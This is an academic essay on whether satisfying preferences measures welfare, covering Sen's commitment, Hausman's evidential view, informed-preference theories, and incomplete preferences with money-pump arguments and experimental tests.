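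## When getting what one prefers is not a benefit

Even if an economist knew exactly what someone prefers, without having to infer it from their purchases, satisfying those preferences might not make the person better off. People prefer things for many reasons, and their own good is only one of them. Economists and philosophers also count a preference as satisfied as soon as the preferred thing happens, whether or not the person enjoys it or even hears about it. Roberto Fumagalli accepts this definition in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, but argues that welfare does consist in satisfying the right preferences.

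### Sympathy and commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. Suppose someone learns that a government tortures its prisoners. If the knowledge makes them ill, that is sympathy, because the prisoners' suffering lowers their own welfare. Acting on sympathy is in a sense self-interested, since relieving the prisoners' pain also relieves their own. If they feel no worse off, but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen first defined a committed act as one that a person chooses while believing that another available act would leave them better off.

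Suppose two people each give £50 to a campaign against torture, and each gives up a weekend trip that would have added, say, 3 units to their welfare. The sympathetic donor sleeps better afterwards, which adds 5 units, and ends up 2 units better off. The committed donor gets a little satisfaction, which adds 1 unit, and ends up 2 units worse off. An economist using the standard method would infer that each donor was willing to pay at least £50 and would record a benefit of at least that much to both, even though the committed donor is worse off.

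Sen also tells a story about two boys, A and B, who find a large apple and a small one. A invites B to choose, and B takes the large one. When A complains that this was unfair, B asks which apple A would have taken. A says the small one, and B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since he got the one he would have chosen. B is reasoning like a revealed preference theorist. If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, B would be right, because B's enjoyment of the large one would have made up for A's loss. A's anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, even though he wanted the large one.

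Sen then widened the definition, because a committed act can happen to be the best one for the person who does it. An honest shopkeeper may profit from a good reputation. Honesty is still a commitment if the shopkeeper would have given the right change even at a loss. In that case, nobody can infer from the shopkeeper's honesty that honesty pays, because the behaviour is equally likely either way:

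$$\frac{\Pr(\text{honest} \mid \text{honesty pays})}{\Pr(\text{honest} \mid \text{honesty costs})} = 1.$$

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses should not shift confidence from one to the other. Someone acting from commitment may make the same choice whether or not it benefits them, so commitment weakens the link between choice and welfare even when the committed person does well.

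Osmani describes three assumptions that Sen found combined in the standard picture of a rational person: their welfare depends only on their own consumption and circumstances, their only goal is their own welfare, and they choose only what serves their goal. Gary Becker's economic models of altruism can represent sympathy by dropping the first assumption and keeping the other two. In these models, we can still infer what benefits people from what they choose, because Becker's altruists choose whatever is best for themselves. But someone who has goals besides their own welfare, or who keeps a promise even when this conflicts with their goals, can knowingly choose what is worse for them.

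Keeping a commitment sometimes feels good, and economists can include that feeling in their models as a benefit to the donor. But Osmani reports Sen's argument that people also value commitments for more than the satisfaction of keeping them, which is why they make large personal sacrifices for them. The sum above already includes the donor's satisfaction, which is smaller than the loss. Someone could object that the satisfaction must have outweighed the loss, or the donor would not have given the money, but this assumes that people only ever act for their own benefit, which is the claim in dispute.

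Sen accepted that self-interest is a workable assumption for most private goods, such as toothpaste, but thought commitment mattered more for public goods, such as roads and parks. Economists valuing a public good often ask households what they would pay for it, including households that will never use it. Suppose a million households say they would each pay £30 a year to stop a developer draining a distant marsh. Many may say so because they think draining it would be wrong. A cost-benefit study that reports £30 million a year in benefits to these households would then be counting moral judgements as gains to the people who made them.

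### Preference as an overall ranking

Hausman (2011), in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, objects to the way Sen describes such cases. He argues that preferences in economics are best understood as total comparative evaluations, which rank options by everything the person considers relevant, including duties. On this definition, the committed donor prefers to give the £50, even though doing so is against their own interest.

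Hausman's definition suits economists' purposes, because a theory that predicts actions from preferences, beliefs and constraints will go wrong if it leaves out any of people's motives for acting. The definition also fits ordinary speech, since someone can prefer that a rare fish survive in a sea they will never visit without thinking that they will be better off. Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists don't need this definition or any other, but grants that Hausman has articulated "a useful model of the theory".

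Suppose we accept Hausman's definition. Write $W(x)$ for how well the person's life goes if $x$ happens. The symbol $\succ$ can then mean either of two things:

| If $x \succ y$ means | Does choosing $x$ show that $y$ is not preferred? | Does $x \succ y$ imply $W(x) > W(y)$? |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ is better for the person | No, because people act on commitments | Yes |
| The person ranks $x$ higher, all things considered | Yes, if they know what they are choosing | No, because the ranking includes commitments |

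Each meaning of "preference" supports only one half of the inference from choice to welfare. An economist who uses the overall ranking to interpret choices, and then counts every satisfied preference as a benefit, has switched meanings halfway through. Hausman's book avoids this switch. It largely defends the way economists use preferences to explain behaviour, but criticises attempts to define welfare in terms of them.

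### Mistakes, strangers and sacrifices

*Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson 2009) points out that false beliefs may lead even people who care only about themselves to prefer what is worse for them. For example, a patient with a cold wants antibiotics because they believe antibiotics kill the virus. The pills have no effect on viruses, and they make the patient feel sick for two days. Taking them satisfies the patient's preference but leaves the patient worse off.

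A defender can say that the patient really wanted to get well. Hausman distinguishes basic preferences, which don't depend on beliefs about what the options are like or will lead to, from non-basic preferences, which do. The preference for health over illness is basic, and the preference for antibiotics is not. Perhaps only basic preferences bear on welfare. But if the patient pays £20 for the pills, the payment reflects the non-basic preference, and economists collect figures of this kind.

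Heathwood (2005) defends a bolder view in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, on which all of a person's actual desires count, including the misinformed ones. Getting the pills is good for the patient in one respect, but it frustrates other, stronger desires, such as the desire not to feel sick, so the patient is worse off overall. The theory can therefore give the right verdict without correcting anyone's beliefs. But a measure of benefit must also count the frustrated desires, and the pharmacy's records show only the desire for pills.

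Other preferences rest on no mistake but still seem unrelated to the person's welfare. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit finding out. If welfare is the fulfilment of all our desires, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

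One response is to require that people know their preferences have been satisfied. This gives the right result for the stranger, but makes welfare depend partly on what people are aware of. If a husband wants a faithful wife and wrongly believes he has one, her affair would then leave him no worse off than if he had no such wish. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, while others think it misses what made preferences attractive as a measure of welfare.

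Parfit turns instead to a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. The stranger's recovery then no longer counts as a benefit to Parfit, unless he wants to be the doctor who finds the cure. But fulfilling a desire about one's own life may not be good for the person who has it. A woman may want to be the one who gives her brother a kidney. That desire is about her own life, but fulfilling it means surgery, some risk and the loss of a kidney.

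Self-sacrifice is an even harder case for the preference-satisfaction view. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch describes a person who knowingly drinks arsenic because nothing else will convince the authorities that the same poison is in the water supply of millions. All things considered, this person prefers to drink. If satisfying preferences is what makes people better off, drinking was better for them than refusing, and they sacrificed nothing. The same reasoning applies to anyone who acts freely and knows the facts, so on this view nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own interests.

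In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood replies that even the simplest desire theory allows for self-sacrifice in some forms, such as one that adds up the satisfaction and frustration of desires over a whole life. Suppose that the drinker's strongest wish at the time is to save the millions, with a strength of 50, and that living on would bring satisfactions worth 3 a year for forty years, or 120 in all. Drinking scores 50, while refusing scores 70, which is 120 minus 50 for the frustrated wish. The theory can therefore count drinking as a sacrifice, because it leaves the drinker 20 worse off even though it is what they most want to do.

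This works with the original numbers, but it can fail if the wish to save the millions is stronger. If that wish had a strength of 80, drinking would score 80 and refusing only 40, so the theory would imply that drinking the poison was in the drinker's interest. It would also imply that the more someone cares about other people, the less they can sacrifice for them. Heathwood also rejects a further argument from self-sacrifice and concludes that self-sacrifice is no problem for such theories. Even if that is right, the defence separates how a person ranks the options when choosing from how well their life goes overall. That distinction is enough to block the economist's inference, because the drinker preferred to drink the poison and was worse off for it.

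### Counting only informed preferences

The most common repair is to replace people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. In 1977, John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have with all the relevant factual information, after careful reasoning, and in "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". The patient's wish for antibiotics is not a true preference in this sense, because it would disappear if the patient knew what antibiotics do. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, but for moral reasons; a sadist might well benefit from getting what they want.

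In *Well-Being* (1986), the philosopher James Griffin required only that people want things with a proper appreciation of what those things are like. This standard is easier to meet, since people can understand what they are choosing without knowing everything. Fumagalli treats the difference as important and distinguishes ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning, from informed ones, which require accurate information and considered judgement.

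Ideal preferences, meaning what people would want for themselves if they were fully informed, can be a poor measure of what benefits them as they are. A hiker lost in fog would benefit from a map, but the same hiker with complete information would know every path on the mountain and have no use for one.

Peter Railton's solution, also from 1986, was to ask what the informed person would want for the uninformed one. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't realise it, and milk is hard to digest and will make the dehydration worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for Lonnie. The hiker's informed self would likewise want the hiker to have a map. David Sobel, a leading critic of such theories, agrees that Railton's version avoids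 confusing the interests of the two selves.

Sobel's remaining objection is that no single person could have all the information. To compare two possible lives fairly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on not knowing about the alternatives. For example, someone may be deciding whether to leave the closed religious community where they grew up. Part of what it is like to stay is never having known anything else. An adviser who has experienced city life can't also know how the community feels to someone who hasn't. The adviser might experience one life, forget it, experience the other and then recover both memories, but their judgement might depend on which life came first.

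Connie Rosati objects that someone who took in all this information might be a different kind of person. A shy person, for example, may have to stop being shy to fully appreciate an outgoing life. Rosati therefore doubts that the actual person would recognise the adviser's judgements as authoritative. Don Loeb goes further and finds it hard to see how the wants of such a different being could bear on the person's good, even when that being wants things for the person's sake. Sobel adds that an adviser used to perfect knowledge might see an ordinary human life roughly as we see life after severe brain damage, and want it to end.

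These objections seem strong against the ideal version, which Fumagalli accepts is untenable, but they are much weaker against the modest one. A patient who learns that antibiotics don't kill viruses is still the same person. Fumagalli argues that information comes in degrees and that how much of it a preference needs can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. Researchers can also directly check some of the information people have, for example by asking factual questions to test whether they understand their options, or by tracking their eyes to see which options they looked at.

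Someone still has to decide which facts the patient needs. The side effects of the pills obviously matter. Learning about the working conditions in the factory that made them could also change a conscientious patient's preference, but it wouldn't change what is good for the patient's health. Deciding to leave that fact out requires some prior idea of what counts as the patient's good. Fumagalli concedes that working out informed preferences usually takes value judgements of this kind, but replies that the same is true of any claim about welfare.

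Requiring preferences to be informed also doesn't resolve the cases of the stranger and the arsenic drinker, because neither involves a mistake. Parfit would still want the stranger to recover no matter how much he learned about the disease, and the drinker knows what is in the glass. Appealing to Railton's adviser, who wants things for the actual person, doesn't settle the arsenic case, because an adviser who also cares about the millions might want that person to drink. To avoid this, the theory has to specify an adviser who wants only what is good for that person, which makes its account of a person's good circular.

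Sarch raises a related problem about what the adviser knows. If full information includes the correct theory of welfare, the adviser will unsurprisingly pick what is good for the person, and the account explains little. If it doesn't, a fully informed person may still want something pointless. John Rawls imagined somebody whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. This person may know everything about grass, music and friendship and still go on counting. Some philosophers accept that counting is then what is good for them. Others conclude that preferences, however well informed, are the wrong basis for an account of welfare.

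### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson draw a different lesson from all these cases. A thermometer reading is evidence of fever without being what fever consists in, and preferences can be related to welfare in the same way. Economists then don't have to say what welfare is. They need only establish that, in the situation they are studying, people tend to prefer what is good for them. Hersch sets out three conditions under which Hausman would allow this inference:

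1. The person has true beliefs about which alternatives are feasible.
2. The person is a competent judge of what is good for them.
3. The person is choosing with the aim of promoting their own welfare.

A commuter who has travelled to work by both bus and train for years now pays £1 more each day to take the train. They know the timetables, the crowds and what both journeys feel like, and they are considering only their own comfort. Their choice is good evidence that the train is better for them, and that the difference is worth at least £1 a day to them. This holds whether welfare is pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else, because on any of these views an experienced commuter is likely to know which journey suits them.

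Hersch describes a smoker who knows that they could quit and rightly judges that smoking is bad for them, but keeps smoking through weakness of will. The first two conditions hold, but the third fails. If the smoker pays £15 for a packet and would have paid £20, the standard method counts £5 of consumer surplus. On Hausman's account, that figure is not evidence that the packet benefited the smoker. Choices are also not evidence of benefit when people have come to want only what they can get, or when they choose for someone else's sake, as the committed donor does.

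*Why Satisfy Preferences?* (Hausman 2012) concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare. That seems too strong. A patient may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and most doctors would think they had a weighty reason to respect the refusal even if they were sure it would harm the patient. Samuelson's case for giving people what they want rested partly on such respect. Governments in a democracy may also have reason to carry out what voters prefer, as Hersch notes. But these reasons concern respect and authority, so they give an analyst no grounds for counting the refusal as a benefit to the patient.

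Hausman argues that economists can tell whether people are good judges of their own welfare without a theory of welfare, by relying on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes people's lives better and illness makes them worse. Hersch suggests that the most charitable way to read this is as extrapolation. Economists check people's choices where the platitudes apply, learn in what sorts of situations people choose well, and then trust their choices in similar situations where there are no platitudes, such as choosing between cotton and polyester for school uniforms.

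Hersch objects that the same method would justify other measures too, since platitudes can equally support life-satisfaction surveys or objective indicators such as life expectancy. If a policy scores well on people's choices and badly on a survey, Hausman's account gives no way to decide which to believe. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also argues that the strategy does not yet fully solve the problem. A thermometer is useful because doctors could test it against other signs of fever. Economists who take no view of what welfare is can test preferences only against the platitudes, which give no guidance in exactly the cases where a measure would be most useful.

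Hausman has acknowledged that the three conditions often do not all hold. When they fail, or when nobody can tell whether they hold, the evidential view gives no guidance. Fumagalli gives this problem more weight than Hausman does, and thinks it better to say outright that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare. The cases of the stranger and the sacrifice are disputed, but so are hard cases for every other theory. In most of life, people's informed preferences concern their own lives, and they find out whether they got what they wanted.

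Fumagalli also argues that people who satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences tend to do better, including by their own goals, than people who satisfy confused ones. This is probably true, but we would expect it even if informed preferences were only good evidence of welfare, so it gives little reason to prefer Fumagalli's view to Hausman's. Railton gives a better argument that satisfying preferences is part of what welfare is. A life could contain everything on a philosopher's list of good things and still not appeal to the person living it. Railton thought that calling such a life good for that person would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Anyone who finds this convincing has a reason to keep preferences, or something close to them, in the definition of welfare, despite the cases of the stranger and the arsenic drinker.

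For an economist collecting data, the two views differ less than the argument between them suggests. On both views, the economist can learn something about the commuter's welfare from the fare, but can't use the smoker's willingness to pay £20 to measure what cigarettes do for the smoker, because the smoker believes on reflection that they would be better off without cigarettes.

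## Incomplete preferences

People facing large choices often can't say which option is better, even when they know a lot about both. Suppose someone could become either a corporate lawyer or a philosopher, knows plenty about both careers, and cares only about ending up in a good one. Law pays more and philosophy is more absorbing, and after months of thought the person still doesn't judge either career better. The standard model can describe this person only as indifferent, meaning that they consider the two careers equally good. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) uses these two careers to show that this description is probably wrong.

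*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) says that economists have often defended completeness by saying that "people, in the end, make choices". People do make choices, but they can choose between options they have not ranked, so testing completeness takes more than a single choice.

### The small-improvement argument

Call the legal career A, the philosophical career B, and the same legal career with an extra $1,000 of pay A+. The argument runs as follows:

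1. The person prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. The person prefers A+ to A.
3. The person does not prefer A+ to B.
4. So the person is not indifferent between A and B, and their preferences are incomplete.

When someone is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one is enough to make them prefer it. Someone who is indifferent between two seats on a train, for example, will take whichever one comes with a free coffee. If the person choosing between A and B were indifferent, then A+, which is $1,000 better than A, would also be better than B. But $1,000 is too little to settle a choice between two such different lives, so the person is not indifferent. Chang credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa and reports that Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later applied it to values and moral requirements.

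The argument assumes transitivity, so one can keep completeness by giving up transitivity instead. *Constructive Decision Theory* recounts that Leonard Savage avoided having to distinguish indifference from incompleteness by using the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete because nobody strictly prefers each of two things to the other. But it is not transitive here, because A+ is not preferred to B and B is not preferred to A, yet A+ is preferred to A. Whether one gives up completeness or transitivity, no single utility function can represent the preferences. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness, and concludes that they need not make rational choice impossible.

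### What else the hesitation could be

The third step is also open to doubt, because the person may have a ranking of A+ and B without knowing what it is. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases, though they mostly discuss which option is better rather than which one somebody prefers.

| Explanation | How A and B compare |
|---|---|
| Indifference | They are exactly equal, so any improvement to one decides the matter |
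| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the person doesn't know which |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison holds |
| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equal, but a fourth kind of comparison holds |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate whether A is better than B |

Chang uses the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea to answer the objection that you just don't know which option is better. You may judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first jasmine but still not better than the coffee. Since the question is only how the drinks taste to you, it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of one drink may fade before you taste the other, so Chang adds an example of two dresses hanging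 side by side.

A sceptic can accept this but object that careers are different, because nobody has that sort of authority over which career would make them happier. Chang replies with a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, and doesn't merely lack evidence that one is better. This example seems less convincing than the drinks, because a thorough committee could reach the same verdict when one candidate was slightly better. But the drinks are the closer comparison for preferences, because whether a person *prefers* law is much more like a matter of taste than whether law would be good for them is.

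A person's preferences aren't incomplete merely because they haven't yet compared the options. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add numbers that nobody has typed into it. On this definition, preferences are incomplete only if the person would still have no ranking after comparing the options.

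Raz held that options like A and B are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, and calls this relation parity. Her argument starts with Mozart and a very bad sculptor, who are comparable because Mozart was clearly the more creative artist. A series of slightly better sculptors then leads from the bad one to Michelangelo. If one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. This closely resembles the old argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, and Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang had anticipated the objection and denies that pairs like Mozart and Michelangelo are borderline cases of comparability.

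John Broome thinks incommensurability is entirely a matter of vagueness. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some are definitely not, and those in between are borderline. "Better than" could work the same way. Broome once supported this view with what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is definitely false that A is better than B, but not definitely false that B is better than A, this asymmetry favours B, so B is definitely better. That would rule out a zone with vague boundaries in which options are definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equal to A.

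Luke Elson has since convinced Broome that the principle has exceptions. Elson likes to holiday in large countries, but does not care about differences in size among large countries or among small ones. France is borderline large. Ireland is definitely not a better destination for Elson than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which would mean that France is definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now puts more weight on the fact that the case for choosing a career in philosophy over law seems to get steadily stronger as the philosophy career improves bit by bit. Vagueness explains this more easily than a zone in which every version of the philosophy career compares with law in the same way.

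Someone trying to measure welfare mainly needs to know whether a person cannot rank options because of ignorance, since more information could resolve that but would not produce a ranking in any of the other cases.

### Many utility functions instead of one

Suppose careers matter to the person in two ways, pay and interest, and that they score A = (10, 2), B = (3, 8) and A+ = (11, 2), where one point of pay is worth $1,000. They would have a complete ranking if they knew how much weight to give to each. With weight $w$ on pay, the total is

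$$U_w(x_1,x_2) = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2.$$

But suppose they can say only that $w$ lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Career | $w=0.3$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 2) | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| A+ = (11, 2) | 4.7 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| B = (3, 8) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A+ beats A at every weight. A beats B only if $w$ is above 6/13 (about 0.46), and A+ beats B only if $w$ is above 3/7 (about 0.43). If the person prefers one career to another only when it is better at every admissible weight, they prefer A+ to A and rank neither of them against B. The extra $1,000 lets A+ beat B at weights between 0.43 and 0.46, where A does not, but A+ still doesn't beat B at every admissible weight.

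No single utility function can represent these preferences, because any two numbers can be compared, but the person can't compare A with B. Giving A and B the same number would wrongly represent the person as indifferent between them. Because A+ must get a higher number than A, it would also wrongly represent the person as preferring A+ to B.

The mathematician Robert Aumann gave the first systematic theory of such preferences in 1962. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes his view that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Aumann used a single function that must give a preferred option a higher number, but a higher number does not always indicate a preference. The middle column of the table is a function of this kind. It can help find an option to which the person prefers no other. But nobody can recover the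 person's preferences from it, because it also gives A a higher number than B, although the person does not prefer A to B.

Later theorists recovered the full equivalence between numbers and preferences by using a set $\mathcal{U}$ of functions. *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures* (2020) gives the definition:

$$x \succeq y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

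The best-known theorem, by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, drops the completeness assumption from von Neumann and Morgenstern's result about lotteries. Suppose a person's preferences over lotteries are transitive and continuous, and satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare. Then, under mild technical conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that the person ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

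*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that a decision maker may consist of several agents, each with their own utility function. One example is a couple who always agree that A+ beats A but disagree about B. It is riskier to interpret one person's preferences this way. The difference between two careers' totals is linear in $w$, so the functions for 0.3 and 0.7 represent the person just as well as the whole range does, and there is no fact about how many opinions the person "contains". Gaps in a person's preferences may also come from beliefs instead of tastes. Someone who knew exactly how much they cared about pay might still be unable to rank the careers because they had no definite view of what lawyers will earn in twenty years.

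### Choosing when nothing is best

Someone with incomplete preferences can still choose sensibly. Sen distinguishes optimal options, which are at least as good as every alternative, from maximal ones, which have no better alternative. None of the three careers is optimal, because none is at least as good as both A+ and B. But A+ and B are both maximal, while A is not, because A+ is better. The person can therefore reasonably choose either A+ or B, but choosing A would be a mistake.

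A finite menu always contains a maximal option as long as strict preferences don't form a cycle. Someone who starts at any option and keeps switching to one they strictly prefer can never return to an option they have left, so they eventually reach one to which they prefer nothing else on the menu.

Sen illustrated the point with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. The donkey is usually described as indifferent, which would make both haystacks optimal, so it should just eat one. If it can't rank them, neither haystack is optimal, but both are still maximal, meaning that no available option is better, and starving is worse than either. Broome calls the donkey's paralysis a failure of rationality rather than a consequence of it.

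Maximal choice also produces a pattern of choices that indifference does not. A person offered only A and B might take either. If A+, which they prefer to A, is added, they might still take B but would never take A. If they had been indifferent between A and B, they would have preferred A+ to both and taken neither A nor B.

### The money pump

Critics argue that incomplete preferences leave people open to exploitation. Suppose someone has A+, and a trader offers to swap it for B. They don't prefer A+ to B, so they may agree. The trader then offers A in exchange for B. They don't prefer B to A, so they may agree again. If they do, they have given up $1,000 for nothing. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) traces this money pump to Chang. In the careers example, swapping A+ for B makes sense only if $w$ is at most 0.43, and swapping B for A only if $w$ is at least 0.46, so no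 admissible weight justifies both swaps.

The person may agree to both swaps, but nothing compels them to, and a trader who relies on it may end up simply having exchanged one career for another. Gustafsson therefore designed a version meant to leave no way out. The person starts with A, and the gap between A and B is wide enough that a few dollars make no difference to it. The trader makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the bargaining:

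1. keep A and pay $1;
2. keep A and pay $2;
3. swap A for B;
4. swap A for B and pay $1.

Someone who refuses all four offers keeps A for free. Gustafsson assumes that people accept an offer if refusing might leave them with something worse and can't get them anything they prefer to it. We can then work out their choices backwards from the fourth offer, which they might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with B less $1 and can't lead to anything they prefer to B, so they take B. This makes the second offer a choice between A less $2 and B, and again they might go either way. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with A less $2 and can't lead to anything they prefer to A less $1, so they accept it and pay the dollar.

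The most doubtful of the argument's premises is that which choices are rational depends only on the options still available, not on those already turned down. Thornley, writing about whether advanced AI systems would have complete preferences, proposes a policy that violates this premise: never choose an option that you consider worse than one you have already turned down. Someone who follows it and has given up A+ for B will refuse to swap B for A. In Gustafsson's version, someone who has turned down B will not pay a dollar for it later, so they can safely refuse all four offers.

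Thornley also proves that the policy never requires people to act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming, and they can predict their own later choices. If the policy made someone take $z$ when they preferred $y$, it would be only because $y$ was worse than some $x$ they had turned down. By transitivity, $z$ would also be worse than $x$. But then anyone who looked ahead would have seen that all their later options were worse than $x$, and would have taken $x$.

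Gustafsson rejects replies of this kind. On his view, A+ is already gone when the trader offers A for B, so anyone who refuses A because they could once have had something better is caring about a sunk cost. That would be a good objection to a policy that overrode people's preferences, but Thornley's policy applies only where people have no preference to act on. In those cases, it seems no worse than tossing a coin.

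Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Thornley and take such arguments to show that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. A commenter on Thornley's essay replied that theorems about avoiding money pumps do exist, and proved one, but granted that it assumes completeness because it assigns every possible swap a price. Broome's position is somewhere in between. He considers a version of the puzzle in which Sartre's student, torn between looking after his mother and joining the Free French, turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain and takes a more dangerous one the next day. Broome thinks that if the options are incomparable, the student may have done nothing wrong on either day, because it is irrational to drop an intention without thought but not to reconsider it. This gives only weak protection against a bad outcome, which Broome counts as a point in favour of vagueness.

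This disagreement matters because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity assume completeness. Gustafsson adds in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the standard argument for transitivity depends crucially on whether such preferences are incomplete or only indeterminate. But even a successful money pump against incomplete preferences would show only that rational people have complete preferences, while economists measure the welfare of actual people, whose preferences may be incomplete.

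Anyone who follows Thornley's policy will also appear to have a full ranking. If they start with A+, swap it for B and then refuse A, they seem to prefer B to A. If they start with B and swap it for A, they seem to rank A at least as high as B. The apparent rankings differ because the offers came in a different order.

### Looking for incompleteness in experiments

Experimenters can't observe a missing preference directly, so they give people an alternative to choosing. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony CD player at a very good price, 34% said they would wait and learn more. When it also offered a better Aiwa player that cost more but was just as good a deal, 46% said they would wait. A second attractive option should not make people less willing to buy, but the result makes sense if they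 couldn't rank the two players. The choices were hypothetical, though, and participants lost nothing by waiting.

Later experiments charged participants for putting off a choice. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants faced 75 menus of lotteries and could answer "I'm not choosing now" to any of them. One menu was drawn at random to determine the prize. Anyone who had deferred that choice had to make it at the end and lost 0.5 euros or pounds from the prize. The fee helps distinguish indecision from indifference, because an indifferent person could pick either lottery for free. Costa-Gomes and colleagues had used a similar fee in a 2022 study with real goods, which compared people who had to choose with people who could pay to defer. Choices were generally more consistent when people weren't forced to make them.

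People's willingness to pay to randomise their choices is also evidence of incomplete preferences. In 2017 Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between lotteries, posing each question three times in a row and telling them so. About 70% changed their answer to at least one question, mostly where neither lottery was obviously better, and about 30% paid a small sum at least once to have a coin decide. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for that. However, people with complete preferences might also pay, either because they like to hedge or because they want to avoid blaming themselves for a bad result.

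*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) instead lets participants pick more than one item from each menu. They know that one menu will be drawn at the end and that they will then make a final choice from it. A participant who picks both A and B from a pair, and then picks B and A+ when A+ is added, shows the pattern described above. Indifferent participants neither gain nor lose by picking both items, so some may pick only one.

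*Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, tests most directly whether people have incomplete preferences. Participants could report that they were unable to rank two gambles, and they were paid according to preferences estimated from their answers, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. About 40% reported being unable to rank a pair at least once, though not often. The rates were similar when participants knew the exact odds, which suggests that the incompleteness came more from tastes than from beliefs. When participants had to choose, they were more inconsistent and reversed their choices more often. Including incompleteness that shows up only indirectly, Nielsen and Rigotti estimate that it affects up to 98% of people.

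The 40% figure is safer, because the higher one depends on treating inconsistent choices as a sign of missing preferences, and such choices can also come from carelessness. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues that the inconsistencies are not all random errors in expressing complete preferences, because people's answers shift systematically with how the experimenter presents the options. This is a good reason to reject random error alone as the explanation, but a person could also have a complete ranking that changes with the presentation.

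### What a partial ranking can support

An analyst who accepts incomplete preferences can still draw some, but not all, of the usual conclusions about welfare. If the preferences of the person in the careers example are good evidence of their welfare, as the analyst must assume, then a policy that moves them from A to A+ benefits them. For a policy that moves them from philosophy to law, the conclusion depends on the pay. At weight $w$, the extra pay that would make the two careers equally good is $6/w - 13$ points, which is 7 at $w = 0.3$ and about −4.4 at $w = 0.7$. So the move benefits them if it comes with more than $7,000 on top of the salary in A, and harms them if it comes with a cut of more than about $4,400. Between those amounts, the analyst can't say that it does either. A cost-benefit study could therefore report compensation as a range instead of the usual single figure.

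Missing data can leave gaps that look the same as incomplete preferences. Chambers and Echenique ask when every utility function that fits a person's purchases must rank one bundle above another, assuming that more is better and the function is concave. Suppose bread costs 1 a loaf, milk costs 1 a litre, and a shopper spends 8 on two loaves and six litres, (2,6). The bundle (5,2) would have cost 7, so the shopper prefers (2,6) to it, and (3,6) is better still. Since (4,4) is halfway between (5,2) and (3,6), every such function must rank (4,4) above (5,2). They prove that the only strict comparisons that hold on every such function are those built up in this way. The purchase doesn't settle whether (4,4) is better than (1,7). Another shopping trip might, but the comparison between law and philosophy may stay unsettled however many job offers a person gets.

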